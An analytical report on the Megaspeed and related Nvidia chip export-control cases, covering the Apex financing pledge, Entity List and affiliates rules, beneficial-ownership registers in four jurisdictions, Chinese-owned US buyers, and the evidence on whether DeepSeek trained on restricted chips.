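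On 24 June 2025, US officials visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed Huang. The Department of Justice (2026) says she was the company's chief executive at the time. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, she was also its chairperson and "one of the key controllers". Yet she had left the board 19 months before the interview.

Megaspeed's own account supports the officials on the basic point. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that, according to the company, she left on 30 August 2025. A chief executive doesn't have to be a director, so the list of directors may have been accurate throughout, but anyone who used it to find out who ran the company would have missed her.

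The ministry did not explain what it meant by a controller. Huang could have had a right to Swiftdata's shares, an agreement with the people who held them, or authority that the staff accepted. The words "one of" imply that there were others. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) goes further and calls Huang the controlling shareholder. Swiftdata owns every Megaspeed share, so that could be right only if she controlled Swiftdata's shares, which the ministry has not said.

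Singapore police investigated Huang for possible offences connected with suspected false declarations about server purchases. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, links this conclusion to the limited information that Singapore had received from the United States and other countries. If that is right, the outcome reflects limited access to foreign records as much as Huang's conduct.

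Police assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned the passport they had impounded in June 2025, and barred her from coming back. She left Singapore the same day. A warning is not a conviction, and no court has tested the police's assessment. The assessment suggests that they had some independent evidence of her role, because otherwise they could not have judged her account inaccurate.

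Tan now describes himself as chairman and chief executive, according to Cheong (2026), in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. The ministry says Huang held those positions during the investigation. The filings list Tan as the sole director throughout, so they cannot show when control passed to him, or whether all of it did. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The ministry has not named the six, and none of them has been in Singapore since the investigation began in February 2025.

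### Apex's claim on the equipment

Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia. On 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Cheong and Liang found the pledge in corporate records (*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026). The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

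A pledge of this kind works somewhat like a mortgage. Speedmatrix keeps and can use the equipment, but Apex can claim it if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations to Apex. The pledge doesn't make Apex a shareholder of Speedmatrix or Megaspeed or give it a vote on their directors, so someone who traced the shares from Speedmatrix to Megaspeed and then to Swiftdata would not find Apex.

A lender can still have considerable power over a company. Secured loan agreements often require the borrower to get the lender's permission before it sells or moves the pledged equipment, takes on more debt or changes owners. They may also entitle the lender to inspect the equipment. Public accounts of the pledge don't give its terms, so it is unclear whether Apex had any of these rights. If it did, it may have been better able than a US inspector to find out where the servers were.

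A company that depends on one financier may do what that financier wants even when no contract requires it. Suppose the Chinese developer in the hypothetical Quillfish case pays Brackwater $15 million in advance for two years of computing time, and Brackwater pledges its servers as security. The developer owns no part of Brackwater and appoints none of its directors. But Brackwater has eleven employees and no other customer of that size, and it cannot buy more servers unless the developer pays again. If the developer asks for all the computing time, or asks Brackwater to move the servers to a different building, Brackwater will probably agree.

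Megaspeed was similar in one respect, because its shareholder had apparently supplied very little of its money. It had almost $3 billion in assets and almost as much in liabilities, so its creditors stood to lose the most if the business failed. It is unclear how much of that debt, if any, Megaspeed owed to Apex.

US law also treated lenders differently from parent companies. If Apex had bought H100s itself, the sale would have needed a licence because Apex had a Chinese parent, but a Chinese lender alone did not trigger that requirement. Alibaba could therefore have financed the purchase of chips that its own subsidiary could not buy without a licence. Chinese companies could also generally rent computing time on those chips lawfully at the time.

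None of this makes the pledge improper, since companies routinely borrow against expensive equipment they buy. A bank with a mortgage on an office block doesn't run the tenants' businesses, and Apex may never have used whatever influence it had. Apex might have needed a US licence even to take possession of the servers after a default, in which case it would probably have had to arrange a sale to somebody else.

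"Lender" may not describe Apex accurately either. Speedmatrix could have owed Apex computing services that Apex had already paid for. Apex would then have been a customer protecting a deposit, and its role would help show who used the chips as well as who paid for them. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) gives this reading some support, describing billions of dollars in prepayments linked to computing rentals.

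### How much money came from Alibaba?

In May 2026, six months before the two journalists published the details of the pledge, the research firm Culper alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases. Culper said Apex may have passed much of the money to Megaspeed to distribute among its foreign subsidiaries.

Culper, a short-seller, stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so it had a reason to present the evidence in the worst light. Short-sellers do sometimes uncover real problems, since they can spend months investigating a single company, but their findings need support from someone with no stake in the share price. The pledge confirms a financial connection between the two groups, but it does not establish that billions of dollars changed hands.

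Stronger evidence on the amounts came later from a Reuters investigation based on Megaspeed's records. *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) summarises the investigation, which put the company's Nvidia deals at $13.3 billion and showed it receiving $3.64 billion from Apex in a single month. That would be more than 12 times Megaspeed's 2024 revenue. If the records are genuine and complete, Culper, whatever its motives, was right about the scale of the financing.

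The $13.3 billion is nearly three times the $4.6 billion or more in Nvidia hardware that, according to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported through affiliates between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed may not have completed all its deals, especially after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and import records can be incomplete. The larger figure therefore doesn't establish the value of the chips Megaspeed received, much less the value of those that reached China.

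Alibaba denies that Apex diverted anything. It called the US decision to blacklist Apex "erroneous" and said it would pursue all legal avenues, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The denial is compatible with the financing, because a company can pay for servers in Malaysia and use them there without moving any chips to China.

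### Two governments, one company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. Singapore opened its own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says it did not learn of the US interest until the end-use check in June, about four months later.

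| Date | United States | Singapore | The companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | | Speedmatrix pledges assets to Apex |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open an investigation | |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | | |
| June 2025 | BIS carries out an end-use check and interviews Huang | Police interview Huang and impound her passport | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
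| August 2025 | | | Huang leaves, according to Megaspeed |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang but warn and bar her | |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four others on the Entity List | Investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues | Megaspeed hires a US law firm to review its compliance |

The Department of Justice calls the June check an "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean law enforcement, while the ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, which suggests that Megaspeed could have refused. Both may be fair, but they imply different things about how freely the inspectors could look around. The ministry also says that the servers under investigation had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, so the check at the Singapore company was more a chance to question Huang and see documents than to count machines.

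After the check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The reason is disputed. According to a New York Times report summarised in the Taiwanese news article *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Commerce halted its inquiry and handed it over after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing a senior Commerce official's approval. Commerce officials replied that no senior official had told the investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. In a joint statement, the two departments described the transfer as the ordinary next step and said that public reporting contained inaccuracies, which they did not specify. They issued the statement only in November 2026, after the press reported that US officials suspected Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

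BIS filed the rule adding the companies to the Entity List on 23 November, and it will normally refuse licences for sales to them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion, and it doesn't have to do so to list a company. The listing is therefore much weaker evidence than a conviction, or even an indictment that sets out specific shipments.

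BIS listed Megaspeed's parent and the company that held security over Megaspeed's equipment, along with Speedmatrix and three other companies in Malaysia and Thailand. This choice suggests that BIS considered the financing relevant to the risk, although the rule does not explain Apex's role or mention Alibaba.

Listing companies one at a time also leaves gaps. The rule names only four companies besides Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex, while Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in 2024. At least three must be missing from the list, unless Megaspeed has closed or renamed them. BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would close much of this gap by covering companies that listed parties own, but it would not cover a company whose only connection to a listed party was a loan.

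### The denials

Since at least December 2025, Megaspeed has denied moving restricted chips to China. In a statement that month, it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out on-site inspections and reviews over six months. It claimed these had "confirmed" there was no evidence of illegal transfers, The Times of India reports. Nvidia has likewise said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

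The US government has not endorsed that conclusion. In a November 2026 statement, it described a continuing criminal investigation and did not say it had cleared the company. Inspectors may well have found the servers they asked to see, but finding no violation on the day of an inspection doesn't establish that none took place. None of the three inspecting bodies has published an account full enough for outsiders to check how many servers it saw or how it chose them.

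Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records, yet in October 2026 its chief executive called the company's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual". Both make sense if Nvidia stopped the sales as a precaution and later decided that the suspicions were unfounded. A supplier that learns of a government investigation has good reason to stop selling, because continuing could make it liable for whatever the investigation finds. The listing is evidence that Nvidia recognised a risk, but it does not amount to an admission that chips had gone missing.

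Megaspeed now says that its US law firm will count all its GPUs and independently verify its compliance with export controls. This is a large job because $4.6 billion would buy nearly 17,000 servers at the rough price implied by the Singapore fraud figures, and Megaspeed's companies are spread over several countries. A count that matched serial numbers to purchase records could do more than the earlier inspections to settle whether servers are missing. However, Megaspeed is paying the lawyers and can decide how much of their report to publish. The count also would not show whose instructions Megaspeed followed when it bought the servers, because that evidence is in its contracts, bank records and messages.

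## What can company ownership records reveal?

Anyone can look up Megaspeed in Singapore's company register and learn that Swiftdata holds all its shares. Swiftdata must tell the Singapore government who ultimately controls it. That filing should be directly relevant to what Alice Huang owned or controlled, but chip sellers and journalists are not allowed to read it.

Governments created company ownership records mainly to fight money laundering. The records help to trace chips only if they are accurate and available to the people who need them. Export law also has to restrict sales based on the ownership they show. In November 2026, journalists found that Chinese companies openly owned Nvidia customers in California, but the ownership had little effect on what Nvidia could legally sell there.

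### Who may read the registers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 24, which it tightened in March 2022, governments should require companies to keep accurate information about their beneficial owners. A public authority should also hold this information unless the country has an equally efficient alternative, and investigators should be able to get it quickly. A government may define a beneficial owner by the size of a stake, with a threshold of no more than 25%, but it must also count people who control a company in other ways. FATF lets governments decide whether to give the public access to the information.

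The table compares the four places that matter most in the chip cases and reflects the rule changes that the United States made in March 2025 and Singapore made in June 2025.

| | United States | Singapore | Malaysia | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state | Most companies, though not listed ones | Most companies | Most locally formed companies, though not listed ones |
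| **Threshold** | At least 25%, or substantial control | More than 25%, or significant control | At least 20%, or effective control | More than 25%, or significant influence or control |
| **Who holds the record** | The Treasury's financial-crime bureau | The company and the registrar | The company and the registrar | The company |
| **Who checks it** | The company certifies its own report | The company, with duties on the firms that file for it | Mainly the company and its secretary | The company |
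| **May a seller or the public look?** | No | No, except to see who is a declared nominee | No | No |
| **How a foreign investigator gets it** | Through a US agency | Through Singapore's authorities | Through Malaysia's authorities | Through Hong Kong's authorities |

The United States has changed course most sharply. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, more than 30 million companies were due to start reporting their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, in January 2024. FATF raised its rating of the United States that March, largely because of the new law. A year later, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies still had to report, but they could leave out any owner who was a US person.

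The law had little time to work, as Hao Global's case shows. Companies founded before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file, so Hsu could buy his first baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 without having told FinCEN anything. Court orders and extensions then moved the deadline to 21 March 2025, the same day FinCEN announced the exemption. Even if Hao Global had filed, Lenovo could not have read the filing, because the law gave access to banks (with the customer's consent) but not to companies that sell goods.

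The exemption matters more for the elusive Colorado company listed as the exporter of the New Jersey "adapters". If the company had filed, the BIS agents, as federal officers, could have asked FinCEN for its owners' names. Whoever set up an empty company to export mislabelled chips might well have lied on the form, but a name would at least have given the agents someone to look for.

Companies in Singapore have had to record their controllers since 2017 and give the list to the registrar since 2020. In June 2025 the government began requiring them to report nominee directors and nominee shareholders too. The public can now see that a director is a nominee, but only the authorities can see who gives the instructions. In the hypothetical Quillfish order, a reseller who checked the company in mid-2024 would have found the clerk's name and nothing unusual. The same search after the change would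 have shown that the clerk was a nominee, if Quillfish had filed honestly, and the reseller could have asked who he was acting for.

Malaysia began requiring ownership reports to its registrar in April 2024, two months before Speedmatrix pledged its equipment to Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Malaysia's 20% threshold is the lowest of the four.

Hong Kong's 2018 arrangement is the weakest for this purpose. A company keeps its own list of significant controllers and must show it to a law enforcement officer on demand. No central authority holds a copy, so an officer usually has to approach the company, which warns it of the inquiry. This falls short of what FATF has recommended since 2022, unless Hong Kong can show that its method works as well as a central record.

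If *The Wire China* is right that Shengda, rather than the registered owner, runs Fortune Global, the controllers' list should show that. But an American investigator would have trouble getting the list, because in August 2020 Hong Kong suspended its agreement with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases. Singapore still helps foreign investigators, but a request based only on a breach of US chip rules is harder to act on, since the breach may not be a crime there.

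### Owners below the threshold

Suppose five investors each own 20% of a company. In Singapore and Hong Kong, none of them would have to be listed as a beneficial owner based on shareholding alone, because none holds more than 25%. The same would be true of a company that reports in the United States. In Malaysia, all five would be listed because each holds at least 20%. If there were six equal investors, each would hold about 16.7%, which is below Malaysia's threshold too.

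The control tests are supposed to deal with this. If one of the five investors gives the director his orders, the company should report that investor whatever the size of the stake. But control is much harder to check than share ownership, because an outsider can count shares but needs messages, contracts or a witness to establish who gives the orders. The company also decides for itself whether anyone meets the test, even when it has something to hide.

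Some of the laws also require companies to name someone even when they cannot identify an owner. In the United States, senior officers count as having substantial control, so a report always contains at least one name. A Singapore company that cannot identify a controller must list its chief executive and the directors with executive control. The person listed may be an employee who owns none of the company.

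Indirect stakes add another difficulty. A woman who owns half of a holding company that owns half of a chip buyer has a 25% economic interest in the buyer (0.5 × 0.5). That meets the American threshold of at least 25%. By the same calculation, it falls just short of the other two 25% thresholds, which require a stake of more than 25%.

### BIS's 50% rule

Registers of beneficial owners identify people, while BIS's Entity List contains mostly companies. For years, the list's restrictions applied only to the parties named on it. A listed firm's separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying controlled goods unless BIS had listed it too or some other rule applied. Sellers could therefore screen a customer by comparing its name with the list.

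On 29 September 2025 BIS changed this with its Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. If one or more listed parties owned at least 50% of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, that company became subject to the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS borrowed the idea from the Treasury's financial sanctions, which have long worked this way. A seller that knew a customer had a listed owner but didn't know the size of the stake had to find out or apply for a licence.

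If BIS follows the sanctions method, the rule can apply to companies in which a listed company has less than a 50% economic interest. Suppose a listed company, A, owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C. A's economic interest in C is only 25%, but C is still restricted because B is itself restricted and its whole 50% stake in C counts. If C owns half of D, D is restricted too, although A's economic interest in it is only 12.5%.

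| Arrangement | Listed firms' economic interest in C | Does the rule cover C? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B, which owns 50% of C | 25% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of B, which owns all of C | 49% | No |
| A owns 30% of C and another listed firm owns 20% | 50% | Yes, because the stakes add up |
| A owns 60% of B, which owns 30% of C; another listed firm owns 20% of C | 38% | Yes, because B's 30% counts in full |
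| A nominee holds all of C for A | 100% | Probably, but the records do not show it |
| A lends C all its money and owns no shares | 0% | No |

A's interest in C is almost twice as large in the second row as in the first, yet the rule doesn't cover C. Any fixed threshold produces some results like this. The justification for counting B's whole stake is that ownership at each level brings influence over the next, and multiplying the percentages understates that influence. This argument is stronger when A owns 60% of B than when it owns exactly 50%, because the other half may belong to a single owner who can block A's decisions.

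BIS could lower the ownership threshold to 25%, but that would cover many more companies with ordinary passive investors. A threshold at any percentage would still miss a creditor that owns no shares, such as Apex.

The rule was in force for six weeks. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, following trade talks with China. On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension ran out, BIS filed an extension to 10 January 2027. It had still not considered the comments on the rule from companies and others, and left them for later.

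A two-month extension is too short for exporters to plan around and makes more sense as part of a negotiation. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects it to the truce between the two governments. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry announced a matching two-month extension of its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations and attributed the decision to the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of December 2026, the United States has a rule about hidden subsidiaries that it isn't applying, and it may decide the rule's future on grounds that have little to do with how chips get diverted.

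### Chinese-owned buyers in California

On 25 November 2026, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) that at least two Nvidia customers in the state had Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies sanctions evasion, did the analysis at the broadcaster's request (Deutscher, 2026, *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*). The evidence came largely from corporate filings and court records.

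RiCloud AI, an Nvidia customer, is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and later a preferred cloud partner, a status that gives it priority access to the most advanced chips. Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings.

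Yuxing's ownership of RiCloud is highly public because Yuxing is listed in Hong Kong. Companies listed there publish accounts and name their subsidiaries, and anyone who acquires 5% of a company's voting shares has to disclose it, a far lower threshold than in any of the closed registers. CBS also noted that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military university and that its chairman used to work for a Chinese technology firm that Australia had examined on security grounds. Those facts might justify more questions, but a degree is very weak evidence of where a company's servers will go.

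RiCloud's customer is more puzzling. This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky. The deal is worth $120 million, or $400,000 per server. According to Deutscher, the importer made a profit of $609,000 last year, so the lease would cost nearly 200 times last year's profit. BIS advises exporters to treat an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business as a red flag. Perhaps the importer is moving into cloud computing and has tenants ready to pay for the servers. A seller would want to see the tenants' contracts, because knowing who owns either company would not show whether those tenants exist.

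The other customer is Aivres, a California server maker whose parent is the Chinese technology group Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. The California company then changed its name from Inspur to Aivres but kept its offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. A seller checking names against the list would no longer have found a match, but a quick search for the company's history would have shown the link to Inspur. Nvidia did not need to search, because it already knew Aivres as an "elite" partner, the top tier of its partner programme.

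Faisal reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. IANS writes that the machines went on to China, but Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the same findings, names the recipients as Megaspeed and a company called Aolani in Malaysia, which provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. Renting servers to Alibaba and ByteDance was generally lawful at the time, so a server that stayed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use was not diverted. The trade records behind the figures show goods arriving in South-East Asia, and IANS offers no separate evidence that they left.

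Ownership mattered so little in California because the relevant rules govern exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it uses the Entity List to restrict exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. When Nvidia or a distributor sells to a company in San Jose for delivery in San Jose, nothing is exported. BIS has not listed Aivres, and even if a 50% rule were in effect, it might not have stopped Aivres from buying chips in the United States. The headquarters rule of November 2023 also concerns exports, so it should apply when a company with a Chinese parent wants to receive the chips abroad, but it doesn't cover the first sale.

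Kommersant notes that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of breaking any rule. The CBS report does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would create a compliance post reporting to its chief executive and board.

CBS linked a third company, Topmost, to a California businessman whom prosecutors had recently indicted for smuggling. Topmost's website describes it as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner. 2CRSi disclosed in October that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". If the client's conduct made 2CRSi suspicious, 2CRSi learned more from dealing with the client than the ownership records revealed.

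On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that the Chinese government owns part of a company Nvidia has called a core strategic partner in South-East Asia, and that the company works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. Partial state ownership may have no effect under either US test. The 50% rule counts only stakes held by listed parties, and governments are not listed, though a stake held by a listed state company would count. The headquarters test depends on whether the Chinese shareholder is the ultimate parent, which a minority investor normally is not. Working with a listed company doesn't put the partner on the list either, though supplying that company with controlled chips would need a licence.

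### Licences for five countries

Before BIS's rule of 19 November 2026, a seller that found no Chinese parent behind a Malaysian buyer could normally ship. The rule requires a licence for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent. A seller that cannot identify who owns a buyer in these five countries can therefore no longer assume that it may ship without a licence.

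Under this rule, Aivres would need licences to export to Malaysia regardless of who owns it, because the exemption depends on the company receiving the chips. BIS could refuse a licence without tracing Megaspeed's shareholders. The drawback is that thousands of honest companies in five countries would also have to apply.

The exemption is loosely drafted. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, it applies to companies that have either their headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Read literally, that includes a company with its headquarters in San Jose and a parent in Shenzhen. Such a company would still be subject to the separate worldwide requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, which should close the gap if the seller knows about the parent. The exporter also has to file reports to use the exemption. The headquarters test would not stop a company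 like Hao Global, which had a Texas address and a Texas owner. Since March 2025, a company like that has not had to tell FinCEN who owns it.

The rule's other main part covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The 512 chips in the Quillfish order would total about 8.1 million. Brackwater could therefore rent them all to its Chinese developer without reaching the threshold, unless it had other chips at the site or at linked sites, which also count towards the total. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

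To comply, data centres and chip exporters must investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by people in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule adds a penalty for mistakes but gives them no new way to find owners, and they have no access to any of the four registers. They can buy commercial databases, read public filings and ask the customer, which is roughly what careful sellers did before.

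The US government's approach to company ownership is awkwardly inconsistent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. Singapore and Malaysia could fairly reply that they collect ownership information from their own companies and the United States mostly does not.

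TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia halted shipments to four of the five countries while it worked out how to comply. Deutscher adds that owners have put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale since the announcement, including thousands of B300s. Each resale creates a new owner who is supposed to be checked. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or the exemption.

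### The case for opening the registers

If sellers have to know who owns their customers, governments could give them access to ownership records. A public register would also let journalists and foreign investigators search without asking permission or alerting the company. C4ADS could establish Yuxing's ownership of RiCloud because Yuxing is a publicly listed company. If Yuxing had been a private Hong Kong company, the analysts could have found its registered shareholders but not its list of controllers.

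The strongest objection to public ownership registers is privacy. Most companies are small, and their owners have done nothing to justify exposing their financial affairs to stalkers, former spouses or kidnappers. In November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened ownership registers to the general public, because it intruded on private life more than was strictly necessary. The EU has since moved to giving access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime.

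Cost is a weaker objection, at least for simple companies. FinCEN estimated that a first report would cost a company with a simple structure about $85. The total across tens of millions of companies would be large, and businesses that will never buy AI chips, such as hairdressers and landlords, would pay nearly all of it.

False filings are a serious problem for tracing chips through ownership records. The United Kingdom opened a public register of the people who control companies in 2016, but for years its registrar accepted filings with hardly any checks. It began requiring directors and controllers to verify their identities only in November 2025. Verification makes it harder to invent a person, but a real person can still claim to own shares that he holds for somebody else.

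In the chip cases, an open and accurate register might have shown who owned or controlled Swiftdata, or whether Shengda controlled Fortune Global. It would have helped little with Hao Global, whose customers in China bought through the company without owning it. The same is true of Janford, if prosecutors are right.

A narrower scheme could get most of the benefit. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, a bank may see a customer's ownership report if the customer agrees. Governments could extend this access to sellers of AI chips and make consent a condition of any large order. Only a few thousand companies buy dozens of servers at a time, so the loss of privacy would be small, and a refusal would itself be useful information for the seller. The seller could compare the report with what the buyer had said. Prosecutors could also bring charges over a false entry, much as Singapore's prosecutors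 have done over statements about the end user.

Records of a company's debts deserve as much attention as records of its owners. Cheong and Liang found Apex's claim on Speedmatrix in corporate records because countries such as Malaysia make companies register any pledge over their assets, so that other lenders know which assets are already pledged. Anyone may search those entries. The one public document that tied an Alibaba company to Megaspeed's equipment existed to protect creditors. If Apex had paid in advance without taking security, there might have been no entry to find.

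## Can investigators tell who trained AI on the chips?

Complete ownership records for Megaspeed would not show whose AI models ran on its servers. An investigator would need the rental contracts and the logs of computing jobs to find that out. None of the prosecutions in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan has publicly established who trained a model on the chips involved.

US officials have accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on restricted chips but have not published their evidence. A clearer public example comes from Indonesia, where a Chinese company reportedly arranged to use Nvidia's newest chips without anyone smuggling them.

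### Why prosecutors can stop before the trainer

The US smuggling statute covers anyone who knowingly sends or tries to send goods out of the country in breach of another US law. Hsu was therefore guilty regardless of whether the recipients trained a language model, ran a chatbot or resold the chips.

Naming the trainer could even weaken a case, because prosecutors would have to support the claim with contracts and logs that are mostly in China, where a US court cannot compel anyone to hand them over. Their witnesses often know only the next buyer. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Shenzhen company that the Justice Department called an AI technology company seems to have been a supplier with its own clients.

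The recipient's identity matters more when the chips stay in a country like Malaysia, because in 2024 and 2025 the need for a licence there usually depended on whether the buyer had a Chinese parent company. The company that received the chips might still have rented them to somebody else.

Investigators could learn more from Willy Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, whose plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He may be able to name the Chinese customers, though a broker wouldn't necessarily know what they did with the servers. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the August 2025 inspection that the defendants allegedly staged, EconoTimes reports. At eight chips each, the real servers would hold nearly 17,000 chips.

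### What training leaves behind

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer can copy to another country and run on different chips. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, so an agent who seizes one can read its serial number and perhaps some record of faults, but not which customer's job it ran. Better evidence is on the servers' disks, in the software that assigned jobs to chips, and in the operator's billing system.

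The finished model can contain hints about the chips it was trained on. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, unlike H100s, can calculate directly with four-bit numbers. But four-bit weights are weak evidence of training on Blackwells, because developers often compress a model to that format after training it on other chips.

The remaining evidence is the developer's own account. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 H800s for about 2.79 million chip-hours. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. The figures are consistent, since 2,048 chips would reach that total in about 57 days. But they cover only the final training, and DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and experiments, so its account of V3 could be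 true even if it owned chips that it did not mention.

### The allegations against DeepSeek

In April 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on China published a report accusing DeepSeek of relying on restricted chips. It cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. Most of these were models that Nvidia had designed for China or A100s that DeepSeek could have obtained before the 2022 controls. The estimate also included about 10,000 H100s, which would point most clearly to a breach. Although it appears in an official report, the estimate is not based on a count of the chips.

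Two months later, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade export controls. The official said DeepSeek also had access to large volumes of H100s and was seeking remote access to US chips in the region's data centres, but declined to say whether it had succeeded in evading the controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

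Both statements could be partly right. DeepSeek might have trained V3 on H800s and later looked for H100s through intermediaries. Nvidia had a commercial interest in what its review found, and it did not publish the review.

In December 2025 the technology publication The Information, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next model. It said the chips were first installed in data centres outside China that passed inspection, and that intermediaries then sent them on to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and called the story far-fetched, but promised to pursue any tip.

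In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This is the most complete public claim about a final trainer, because it includes a developer, a type of chip and a likely location. But the official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips or how the government knew. Investigators can learn who trained a model, perhaps from intelligence, without being able to trace any of the chip purchases.

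The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model, so outside researchers who find no such signs can't tell whether DeepSeek removed them or never used the chips. The December report does not necessarily corroborate the February one, since the journalists' sources and the official may have relied on the same information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters this time either. China's embassy in Washington criticised US export controls in general terms.

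Public accounts of the US and Singapore charges do not name DeepSeek as a recipient. In a court case, DeepSeek's lawyers could see the evidence and challenge it, but an anonymous briefing gives them nothing specific to answer.

### Paper trails inside China

Chinese procurement documents often name the buyer, while most of the smuggling cases do not. In April 2024 Reuters reported from tender records that ten Chinese organisations had acquired servers containing restricted Nvidia chips since the rules tightened the previous November. The buyers included an AI institute in Shandong and the earthquake administration of Hubei province, and the sellers were little-known Chinese retailers. The tenders are good evidence of who wanted the servers but weaker evidence of diversion, because Reuters could not establish whether the retailers had bought their stock before the restrictions took effect.

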